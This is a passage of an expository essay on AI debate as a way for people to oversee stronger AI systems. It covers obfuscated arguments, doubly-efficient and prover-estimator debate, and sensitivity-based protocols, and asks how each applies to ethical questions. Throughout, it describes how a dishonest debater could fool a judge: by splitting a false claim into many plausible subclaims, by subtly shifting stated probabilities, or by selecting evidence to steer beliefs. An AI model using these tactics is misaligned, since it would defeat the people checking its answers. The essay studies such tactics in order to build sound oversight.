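Barnes and colleagues had already noticed that counting problems can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose both debaters know how many primes there are in a long range of numbers. They can also count the primes in a very short part of the range, but for longer parts they have only good estimates. Alice overstates the total by eight and adds four to her estimate for each half. Bob can't tell which half is further from the truth, so he disputes one at random, and Alice divides its excess again. After six halvings, the excess in the disputed part averages one eighth. By the time the part is short enough for Bob to count, Alice's figure for it is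 probably correct.

In both examples, the debaters know the overall answer to a problem but lack information about its parts. Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that is extremely hard to factor. Alice says that the number has no prime factors. She picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he could factor the number if he could reliably tell which. If the debate continues to a single candidate, the judge can test it with one division. But there are more than 10^308 candidates up to the square root of RSA-2048, and Bob has to guess which half to pursue at every step.

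Bob can also argue that a primality test shows the number is not prime, and he can prove that the test is correct. Alice can reply, as he did, that his proof contains a mistake she can't find. If the judge checks a random step in Bob's proof, it will be correct, but a random step in Alice's argument will almost certainly be correct too.

Barnes and Christiano do not believe this example would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find one would then be evidence that his proof is sound, but the judge could infer little about her argument from Bob's failure to find a factor. Barnes and Christiano expect this distinction to be harder to draw in other cases, and point out that some incorrect proofs have passed as correct for years.

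The researchers thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published dishonest argument trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every claim. A judge could not identify these arguments by their length, because honest ones were long too. Two honest trees had around 30 claims each when they were less than half complete. The largest disagreement at their leaves was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater.

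Small differences like these matter when every claim has to be true. If 30 independent claims are each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 74 percent. At 96 percent each, it is 29 percent.

The evidence that judges could not tell the two kinds of tree apart is weak. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments and looked them over, but had not shown the problem robustly in experiments. The logic example shows that such arguments exist, but not how often a trained debater could make one that looks like ordinary reasoning.

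### From NEXP to MA

Before this, cross-examination had seemed to extend debate well beyond PSPACE. When Alice and Bob debate a long computation by repeatedly halving it, the judge has to read the program's memory at each midpoint. If the memory is too large to read, Alice can only describe it vaguely, and can mean different things by the same description in different rounds. Cross-examination prevents this by letting Bob ask a copy of Alice, saved at the start, about any single bit of memory at any moment of the computation. If her answers are consistent, they amount to a complete record, and Bob can find the step where it breaks the rules.

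Barnes and colleagues reported that with this addition, debate with optimal play can answer questions in NEXP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that can take exponential time to check. The proof can also be exponentially long, so nobody could write it out. The team hoped that AI debaters would have clever ways to represent such arguments and could show the judge small parts of them.

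Barnes and Christiano came to see this hope as too optimistic. If the debaters run in polynomial time, they wrote, people can trust only conclusions in MA. MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is a version of NP in which the judge can use randomness. It contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that such a judge can check in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. In terms of complexity classes, debate is then hardly more powerful than a single system that presents an answer for the judge to check.

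A reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, so that each can quote the other's unsupported claims. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write out, which again limits debate to MA.

Debate could still save the judge a lot of work, because two AI systems can write and search an argument far too long for any person to read, and the judge need only look at the disputed step. Barnes and Christiano think that judges can trust an argument if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. They doubt that this covers many important decisions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still listed obfuscated arguments as an area of active research. Later that year, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*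 (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) presented a protocol that mitigates the problem under certain stability assumptions.

### Finding a flaw and settling it

In an obfuscated argument, the judge could check any leaf, but nobody knows which one is false. An uncheckable leaf is a different problem, because the debaters may have found the exact claim on which they disagree, but the judge has no reliable way to decide it. With enough computing power, Bob could find a factor of RSA-2048 and win, but that power would probably not help him if the debate ended on the claim that breaking a promise to a dead person wrongs that person.

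The OpenAI team had tried to keep final claims that could not be checked out of its experiments. It wanted questions with one clearly right answer that the debaters could explain, and someone outside the debate settled what ambiguous wording meant. Many philosophical questions would not have met these conditions. A reader of the first write-up gave the example "Are viruses alive?", which people can stop asking once they see that it depends on a vague definition. The reader added that people may not be able to drop questions of value in this way, because someone who asks whether it is right to do A or B still has to do one or the other.

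An uncheckable leaf also gives a debater a reason to obfuscate. Suppose Alice's case depends on the premise about the dead, which the judge thinks is equally likely to be true or false. Alice cannot settle the premise, but she might break it down into the claims that people have interests in what happens after they die, that breaking a promise can harm those interests even when the people no longer exist, and that this harm wrongs them. If Bob challenges one of these claims, she breaks that down too.

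Suppose she manages to do this as neatly as in the logic example. After five rounds the premise rests on 32 subclaims. If the premise is true, they are all true, and if it is false, exactly one of them is false. The premise has a 50 percent chance of being false, so each subclaim has a one in 64 chance of being false. The judge sees only the subclaim on which the debate ends, finds it more than 98 percent likely to be true, and decides for Alice, although the premise is still only 50 percent likely to be true.

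Bob will probably miss the false subclaim, and even if he finds it, the judge may not recognise it as false. In the RSA example, a judge with unlimited time could divide by every candidate and eventually find a factor. Here the judge could consider all 32 subclaims and still accept every one.

This tactic would be hard to forbid, because honest philosophers also break premises down, often to find out which part they doubt. The judge could write down their confidence in the premise beforehand and become suspicious if it rises from 50 percent to 98 percent, but a good argument would have the same effect.

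Real philosophical claims rarely split this neatly. A subclaim may be as doubtful as the premise it supports, and Bob can then attack it. So the tactic depends on Alice finding subclaims that each seem more plausible than the premise, as any philosopher tries to do when defending a disputed one.

### Knowledge that experts cannot turn into steps

According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can often be justifiably 90 percent confident in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning much shorter, and they may trust them from experience. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will become messy while another will stay simple. This feeling could help an honest debater recognise an obfuscated argument, but the judge has no reason to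 share it.

A debater could try to break down a claim that rests on experience by stating how often a rule of thumb worked in the first half of all past cases and how often it worked in the second half. The opponent would then dispute one of the two rates. But Barnes told Filan that an AI system would probably not remember how well the rule had worked on each part of its training data.

Philosophical intuition is similar in some ways. People can feel sure that an act is wrong before they can say why, and the principle they then offer is often less certain than the judgement. Philosophers who have read many arguments may also sense a fallacy before they find it. They can learn how far to trust that sense because someone often finds the fallacy later or shows that the argument was valid.

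Physicists can test their hunches by experiment, but moral intuitions are harder to test because philosophers have no independent list of moral truths to compare them with. A strong intuition about promises to the dead may come from careful thought about many cases or from upbringing, and the person who has it may not know which.

This also limits a remedy that Barnes and Christiano were considering, which was to find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data instead of checking each answer by debate. The data for physics can include experimental results, but the data for ethics would be mostly what people have said and felt about right and wrong. A model that predicted this perfectly would also reproduce any errors that people share.

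Choosing judges would also be harder in moral philosophy. The OpenAI team could screen people with an easy physics quiz to make sure they would need the debate. A similar quiz in moral philosophy would need an answer key, and philosophers disagree about the correct answers.

### Opposed worldviews

One reader of Barnes and Christiano objected that most bad arguments are not of this kind. The reader said that people argue most about questions on which their worldviews conflict, and that each worldview is nearly self-consistent. For example, an atheist tells a Christian that God cannot explain the complexity of life, because God would have to be even more complex. The Christian replies that God is perfectly simple, and that simple things are more powerful than complex ones. The reader traced this reply to Plato's philosophy, in which it makes sense. The reader thought that two people with such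 different assumptions would never compare their proofs and agree that each step is valid. Another reader answered that the Christian could say the same about the atheist, since all arguments rest on unproven assumptions.

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* argues that debates between people almost never have a structure that software can map as premises and conclusions. Developers can train AI debaters to argue in separate claims, but the claims may then leave out the reasons people disagree.

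In AI debate the judge decides the disputed step, so the debaters don't have to agree on anything. The objection therefore applies mainly to the judge, who also has a worldview. Bob can use cross-examination to find out exactly what Alice means by "simple", but the debate may still end on the claim that simple things are more powerful than complex ones. A judge who holds the Platonic view would accept that claim, while one who thinks like the atheist would reject it, and each would be consistent with their other beliefs. Two equally careful judges could therefore reach opposite verdicts after the same perfectly played debate.

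## A review of studies on caffeine, with human judgement as an oracle

If careful judges can disagree about the last claim, a theorem about debate needs some standard for a right answer. The theory of doubly-efficient debate takes human judgement itself as the standard and asks how little of it a debate needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain their model with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan in ordinary language:

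1. Search the literature for studies on the question.
2. Drop every study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a random-effects model, a statistical method that allows the true effect to vary between studies.
4. Look for the causes of that variation.

A program could carry out most of this plan, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, and nobody can write down the exact rule that experienced reviewers follow. The model therefore represents human judgement as an oracle, H, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The plan becomes a program that sometimes consults H, and T is the number of steps the program takes.

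Alice and Bob may also consult H, but in practice they predict what a person would answer. Only the judge's questions go to real people, so only these take up people's time. After training, nobody asks people anything, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### One step out of the whole review

Alice writes out every step of the plan, with the answers she expects from H and the passages from each study that support her decisions. Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier lines it depends on, asks H at most one question, and decides for Alice if the step is right.

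Suppose the search finds 400 studies. Checking the review in full would take 400 human verdicts on flaws, while the debate takes one. Bob can't win by challenging any step if Alice has followed the plan correctly. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the plan himself and comparing his record with hers.

The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, where T is the number of steps in the plan. For a plan of a million steps, the logarithm is about 20. The number of human answers does not depend on the plan's length. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than carrying out the plan would take, and the judge does far less. A dishonest opponent gains nothing from unlimited computing power.

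Obfuscated arguments cannot arise here, because both debaters can predict H's answer at every step. But Alice has to be able to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge, a limit that Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out. Within that limit, the researcher can simply ask whether caffeine helps and leave Alice to supply the plan, along with a justification whose steps H can judge like any others.

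The proof works for any H, which complexity theorists call relativising. Shamir's theorem about a single prover does not relativise, because his method requires writing out the judging rule in full.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, nevertheless look for a method that needs only one system. They object that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. Their alternative works when a plan is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of H's answers change. Suppose the caffeine result would survive changes to any 5 percent of the 400 verdicts. A system that otherwise follows the plan could then report a false result only by misreporting more than 20 verdicts. Sixty random checks would have less than a 5 percent chance of missing all of them.

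The system also has to prove that it followed the rest of the plan. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by returning the system to a saved state before each question, so that its answer cannot depend on the other questions. In the paper's test, the oracle was a program that recognises handwritten digits. The verifier consulted it about 76 times, even for computations that would have needed 67 million consultations if run in full.

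Not every plan has such a shortcut. If the result depends on all of H's answers, a judge facing a single untrusted system may have to check them all. Many philosophical arguments similarly depend on all their premises, so rejecting one is enough to block the conclusion.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers will not always agree on whether a study is flawed. In a second version of the protocol, H therefore answers each question "yes" with some probability. Alice might state that a person would call a certain study flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob accepts this figure, the debaters draw the answer at random. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. The answer is "yes" if the result is at most 3/4. Neither debater can bias the result as long as the other chooses at random.

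If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 3/4.

Small errors in Alice's figures can add up over a long plan, so the theorem uses a number K to measure how sensitive the plan is to H. If every probability in H shifts by at most one percentage point, the plan's chance of returning "yes" shifts by at most K points. The number of human answers the judge needs is proportional to K squared, so it stays constant only if K does not grow with the length of the plan. In the worst case, K grows as fast as T.

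The constant is large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires Alice's figure to lie within 1/600 of the raters' and has the judge collect about 20 million answers. Fewer would probably be enough, but estimating a share of 3/4 that precisely, with 95 percent confidence, still takes about 260,000 answers. For a review of 400 studies, having a panel of reviewers read everything would be less work.

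The theorem covers plans that would return "yes" more than two thirds of the time or less than one third. The honest debater wins at least 60 percent of debates about these plans, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable.

Now suppose a plan has a single step, which is to ask an expert in ethics whether breaking a promise to a dead person wrongs that person, and report the answer. If experts are evenly split, an honest Alice states a probability of 50 percent, Bob has no grounds to object, and chance decides the answer. If she stated 80 percent, Bob would object and win. Over many debates, the protocol reproduces the experts' even split, which is outside the range the theorem covers.

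If 70 percent of the experts say "yes", the theorem applies, and "yes" counts as the right answer. A majority vote over 101 such debates would return "yes" more than 99.9 percent of the time. That makes the vote a reliable measure of what most experts think, but the other 30 percent may still be right about the promise.

### Correct by the standard of H

In this model, an answer is correct if the plan produces it when H answers every question. In a follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving say the aim is to give AI systems the same training incentives as unlimited human judgement would. Irving notes that the theory assumes the full procedure would give a safe answer. That assumption can be false if H makes systematic errors, which are a central concern of the UK AI Security Institute's safety case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate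 can work when H is wrong about some questions.

Suppose reviewers see no flaw in trials where students could taste which drink contained caffeine. A perfectly played debate would then accept those trials, as a full review would, and both might overstate caffeine's effect. But the students' exam results do not depend on what reviewers think, so a trial with caffeine pills could expose the mistake, and reviewers might then change their standards.

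No trial could do this for the claim about promises to the dead, and people would judge any new argument about it with the same faculties they used to reach the original verdict.

Choosing the plan is also harder in philosophy. One plan might be to collect intuitions about many cases and adopt the principle that fits most of them. Another might be to start with a principle and discard intuitions that conflict with it. Debate could carry out either plan correctly, and the two could give opposite answers. If Alice has to justify her choice of plan, H must decide a dispute about method on which philosophers disagree.

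### "Don't know" as an answer

The basic model assumes that people can judge every step of the plan. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* drops this assumption by adding a second oracle, D, for what the debaters know. Either oracle may answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and may also answer some to which H replies "don't know". But the post assumes that some longer program consulting only H could reproduce each of D's answers.

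This suggests a debate in two stages. Alice first writes a short argument that uses D's answers, and Bob disputes one of them. Alice then expands only that answer into steps that H can judge, Bob picks one of these steps, and the judge checks it. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into another 1,000, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

The saving disappears if Alice answers "yes" or "no" where D's true answer is "don't know". Her argument may then be obfuscated, as in the RSA example, and Bob would have to expand every step to find the error.

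Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the RSA case, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. Bob knows the right answer, so he can expose a false one. But if the copy replies "don't know", Bob still has to show that his problem is about as hard as the original. The approach also fails for some cryptographic problems where nobody can efficiently create a question of the right kind together with its answer.

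To use this test on an ethical premise, Bob would need a similar question whose answer he knows and Alice does not. It is hard to see where he would get one, since even if he invented a new case, he would have no better way than Alice to know the right verdict.

The "don't know" answer may still be useful in philosophy. If H does not know whether the dead have interests, an honest Alice must record this, and the plan can specify what follows. For instance, the judge could get the conditional result that breaking the promise wrongs the dead person *if* the dead have interests. This works only if people admit when they do not know, and many would answer "yes" or "no" because the claim strikes them as obvious.

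### Can every AI step become a series of human steps?

One objection is that some AI reasoning may not break down into steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* addresses this with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, a simple model computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so the human version of the AI's reasoning should be longer by at most a polynomial factor.

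Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that the polynomial might be too large to be usable. If n steps for the AI became n² steps for people, 1,000 steps would become a million, which Alice could write out. If they became n^100, she would need 10^300. The human-judgeable argument could be much longer than the AI's computation for a rule of thumb a model learned from experience, because the argument might have to go through all the training data.

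The reply also leaves open what the human steps would establish. Suppose a neural network answers "yes" to the question about promises to the dead. Its calculation consists of additions and multiplications, any of which a person could check. If Alice writes them all out and Bob finds no mistake, the judge learns that the network answers "yes", but not whether "yes" is the right answer.

The steps would have to form a procedure that people have reason to trust on the question itself. Trial division is such a procedure for factoring a number like RSA-2048, although it is far too slow. The Church–Turing thesis applies once such a procedure exists, but it does not imply that one exists for ethics.

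The reply works better if the right answer to an ethical question is whatever people would conclude after long reflection. Reflection is then the computation to simulate, and H could judge steps such as "would this objection change your mind?" But a simulation would settle the question only if the reflection ended, and if everyone would reach the same conclusion whatever order they read the arguments in.

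### Checks that people carry out wrongly

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for the human being wrong about a fact that does not depend on human opinion. One person questions one language model about a fixed claim. The guarantee depends on two numbers that someone must supply for each type of check: q, an upper limit on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c, a lower limit on how often the person performs the check correctly.

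A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). Each passed check multiplies a running score by the reciprocal of this bound, and a failed check ends the review in rejection. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5 percent, whatever the model does.

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random check misses it 99 percent of the time. With c = 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the risk of falsely accepting the schedule to 5 percent.

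At every check, the organiser could also reject a good schedule by mistake. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is the product, over all checks, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the organiser checks correctly. After 300 checks at c = 0.9, it is practically zero. To keep it at 90 percent, even with a model that always answers adequately, the organiser could make no more than about one mistake per 2,800 checks.

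The theory does not cover contested judgements or claims without a definite truth value. Its formula does apply to an uncheckable leaf that has a definite truth value. If nobody can rule out that a false premise would pass every time, q is 1 and each passed check multiplies the score by 1, so endorsements from any number of judges would add no evidence for the premise.

Zhang and colleagues have not yet measured q and c for people, but they ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. On difficult graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 percent of the right initial answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 15 percent of the wrong ones, without Sonnet changing its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25 percent of the right answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to check the hardest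 claims. The theorems do not cover these results because Haiku was free to choose its own questions.

### Steering the judge without a false verdict

Even a debate that ends with the right verdict can influence what the judge believes about other matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an imagined debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can prove that the bridge is unsafe by selecting evidence that also points to poor maintenance, although nobody has asked about the cause.

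Their theorems concern a narrower version of this problem, in the protocol for uncertain judges. In it, Alice shifts all her stated probabilities slightly up if a hidden hypothesis is true and slightly down if it is false. With K = 1, a shift of less than 1/2,400 is too small for an honest Bob to challenge successfully, and it changes her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But the shifts affect the random outcomes of the steps, and over several million steps the record can reveal a lot about the hypothesis.

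As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over a run of recent steps. Averaging over 10,000 steps makes a constant shift detectable at a hundredth of the usual size, though the judge has to do more work. The work is motivated by the concern that true but selective evidence changes people's beliefs, but the theorems do not show that it does. They measure how much information the record contains, whether or not the judge notices it. The remedy also would not stop Alice from selecting evidence.

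Selective framing causes a further problem when H sets the standard of correctness, because H answers each question as worded. Suppose 70 percent of people say that breaking the promise is wrong when the question describes the dying person's trust, but 40 percent say so when it describes the living people whom breaking it would help. Each figure is correct for its wording, so Bob cannot win by disputing either. If Alice writes the plan, she can choose the wording that favours her. Bob can object that she has not adequately justified that wording, but H would have to settle that dispute too, and H's answer may again depend on how the debaters word the question.

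## A claim backed by most published papers, and arguments that tolerate errors

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step, so it cannot handle arguments too long to write out. Two later protocols let her break a claim down during the debate, as in the original proposal. In both, Bob can win without finding the flaw in her argument, but Alice can win only with an argument that a few errors would not overturn.

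### Bob estimates and Alice looks for his mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, offers subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. At the start of each round he has already given a probability for the claim under discussion. The round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
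2. She breaks the claim down into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. If these new probabilities imply a different figure for the claim from the one Bob gave before, and Alice named the right direction, she gains points in proportion to the difference. If she named the wrong direction, she loses points.
5. She picks one subclaim for the next round.

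In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and that verdict replaces the implied figure. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and each round counts several times as much as the one before. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob's first estimate is closer to her answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to attack the false one and had a one in ten chance of picking it. Now he gives each subclaim a probability of 90 percent. If Alice picks a subclaim, says that 90 percent is too low, and the judge checks it, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 90 percent is too high does no better. If she splits the chosen subclaim into ten more in the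 same way, Bob says 99 percent for each.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing a long computer program. A reviewer often cannot find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask the programmer for tests of those parts. If the code is so tangled that neither can find the faults, the reviewer can give it a low probability of working, and the programmer cannot show that this estimate is unreasonable.

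The general result is that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, and who needs only moderately more computation than she does. The proof constructs this Bob by adjusting his estimates wherever Alice could exploit them. Each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out the construction, and the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that training would find him. The bound on his size also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in a step. It includes a factor of about a million for ten subclaims and more than 10^59 for 99, so each step can have only a few.

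Bob's score in the last round depends on the judge's verdict, so he does best by predicting the judge, even when the judge cannot check the remaining claim. If he thinks a moral premise is 50 percent likely to be true but knows that the judge will accept it, he has to say 100 percent to avoid losing points.

### The stability condition

Bob can also use his estimates to cheat. Suppose Alice is right, and her argument has 100 subclaims that are all true and all necessary. Bob pretends that exactly one of them is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim a 99 percent chance of being true and the main claim a 0 percent chance. These estimates are consistent with each other. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the main claim but by only one point about any subclaim, so Alice gains very little by exposing him.

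Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's argument to be stable. In their main theorem, this means that if the probability of every subclaim is off by less than some small number ε, the probability of the main claim is off by less than half of ε. An appendix instead lets the error grow by up to a factor ρ from the subclaims to the main claim. Bob's trick works because this factor is 100 in his example. Scientists who combine many studies make a similar check by leaving out one study at a time and seeing how much the overall result changes.

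Stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each human judgement that the argument needs. Alice can then replace each judgement with a majority vote over the pieces of evidence for it. John von Neumann described this method in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent, so someone has to know that it is.

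The guarantee concerns Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to the strategy that is best for them, given that the other will respond as well as possible. Here Alice commits first. If she knows the answers to her subclaims and nearly always has a stable argument, then in every such equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly, which is more than 96 percent when ε is one percent. This is an average over many questions, so the verdict in a single debate may still be wrong. To approach this equilibrium in training, the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

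Alice needs a stable argument to win with the truth. On average, Bob's estimates stop her from profiting from lies even when her argument is unstable. The paper therefore describes stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety.

### The dispute over whether this solves the problem

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explained the protocol to other researchers and acknowledged that they had not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes replied in the comments that she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Irving replied that he agreed.

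Jacob Pfau, who wrote the 2025 safety case with Irving and others, asked Barnes to elaborate. He thought that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would learn something significant from the paper, namely that such arguments should only threaten completeness. They can stop an honest Alice from winning, but need not let a dishonest one win. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem this way. She said a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then also ignores many honest ones, and the original task was to tell the two apart. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post.

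She explained to another reader that the stability condition excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all of its steps. The condition would then seem to exclude the proof that a primality test works, which was the honest debater's best evidence that RSA-2048 is not prime.

Irving required that the argument be stable and compact, and that Alice know how to answer the claims in it. Without the last requirement, she could rewrite a question in an algebraic form for which there is always plenty of independent evidence, even if she couldn't work out what it was. Irving also told a reader that the two debaters need to know the same things, as two copies of one model would. If Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could hide a flaw from him.

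Barnes and the protocol's inventors therefore agreed on what they had proved. How often honest arguments are stable is still an open question. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics debates had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Pfau suggested a harder case, in which the debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses some other theorem, and only they, not the judge, can see the proof. They would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like. It is also unclear what independent evidence could support a philosopher's sense that a principle is contrived.

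### Checking one paper instead of all of them

Li and colleagues later presented a protocol in which Bob estimates nothing. In their example, an AI agent has finished a social science research project, and one of its claims is that a statistical assumption is justified. Suppose the judge would accept this claim if most of the correct, published papers in the field supported it. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. The aggregator is the agreed rule for turning answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim, in this case a majority vote.

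Alice lists the papers and marks two thirds of them as supporting the assumption. If at most half actually support it, at least one sixth of all the papers are falsely marked. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks a paper at random from those marked as supporting, he has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a false mark.

If Alice marks only 50 out of 99 papers as supporting, a single false mark could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol spares him this work. He shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses. The exact figures for 99 papers are as follows:

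| Papers marked as supporting | False marks if there is no majority | Sensitivity | Chance that one check finds a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 51 | at least 2 | 25.5 | at least 3.9% |
| 56 | at least 7 | 8 | at least 12.5% |
| 66 | at least 17 | 3.9 | at least 25.8% |
| 80 | at least 31 | 2.6 | at least 38.8% |
| 99 | at least 50 | 2.0 | at least 50.5% |

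### Fractional block sensitivity

The third column gives the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's argument, which Li and colleagues define for any aggregator. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them, and to no others, reverses the conclusion. When she marks 66 papers as supporting, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. Fractional block sensitivity measures how many sensitive blocks fit into the argument without overlapping, when a block may also count as a fraction. It is the solution to a linear program, meaning a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible within limits that are also sums:

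*Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of at least 0. Maximise the sum of all the weights, provided that for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.*

A general theorem about linear programs says that a second problem, called the dual, has the same solution:

*Give each subclaim i a weight t(i) of at least 0. Minimise the sum of all the weights, provided that the weights within every sensitive block add up to at least 1.*

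Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight in the dual. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1. If all the weights add up to ρ, Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give 4, the value for a share of two thirds when the number of papers is very large. If a claim needs all of its n premises, each premise is a sensitive block by itself. These blocks do not overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is n. Denying such a claim is much easier for Alice. She can mark one premise as false, and the sensitivity is then only 1, since Bob has just that premise to check.

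Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their appendix that this number equals the factor ρ in their stability condition. The robustness that Chen and colleagues require of a plan in their single-AI method is a special case. If the result of the caffeine review survives changes to any 5 percent of the verdicts, its sensitivity is at most 20.

### Several levels, and the number of checks

Most debates have more than one level. The participants agree on a limit for the sensitivity ρ at the start. At each level, Alice breaks down the current claim and answers every subclaim. She loses at once if these answers do not yield her earlier answer to the current claim, or if ρ is above the limit. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim at random and the debate moves to it. After d levels, the judge decides the remaining claim.

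If Alice's original answer is false, there is a probability of at least 1/ρ that the first subclaim Bob draws is one she has answered falsely, and the same holds at every later level. She therefore loses with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. To make it very unlikely that she wins with a false answer, Li and colleagues repeat the debate a number of times proportional to ρ^d log n, where n is the length of the question. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, she wins a single run with a false answer with a probability of at most 63/64, and the probability that she wins 191 runs in a row is below 5 percent. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every run, so repetition does not hurt her.

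To see how much work this saves, take two arguments with three levels. In one, every claim rests on five premises that must all hold. In the other, every claim rests on a majority vote over 99 papers or other pieces of evidence, with two thirds in favour:

| | Five necessary premises | 99 pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at each level | 5 | about 4 |
| Leaves after three levels | 125 | 970,299 |
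| Checks needed to find a lie, on average at most | 125 | about 64 |

The protocol doesn't help with the first argument, because anyone could check all 125 leaves once. In the second, the tree is thousands of times larger, but the debaters avoid nearly all the work. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human verdict for either argument, but the debaters would first have to work through all the leaves, and Bob would have to know which one was false.

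Li and colleagues also obtain a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to tailor his strategy to Alice's.

In the model, the judge's verdict at a leaf is correct by definition. If a real judge wrongly rejected one percent of true leaves, an honest Alice would have about an 85 percent chance of losing at least one of the 191 runs. Developers would have to allow occasional losses and would need more runs to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

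### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their protocol. The bound applies even to a checker that sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help it, can question Alice freely and can choose each leaf based on earlier verdicts. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves contain the same question, a checker that gives the right answer at least 95 percent of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d human verdicts. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is at least 58 verdicts.

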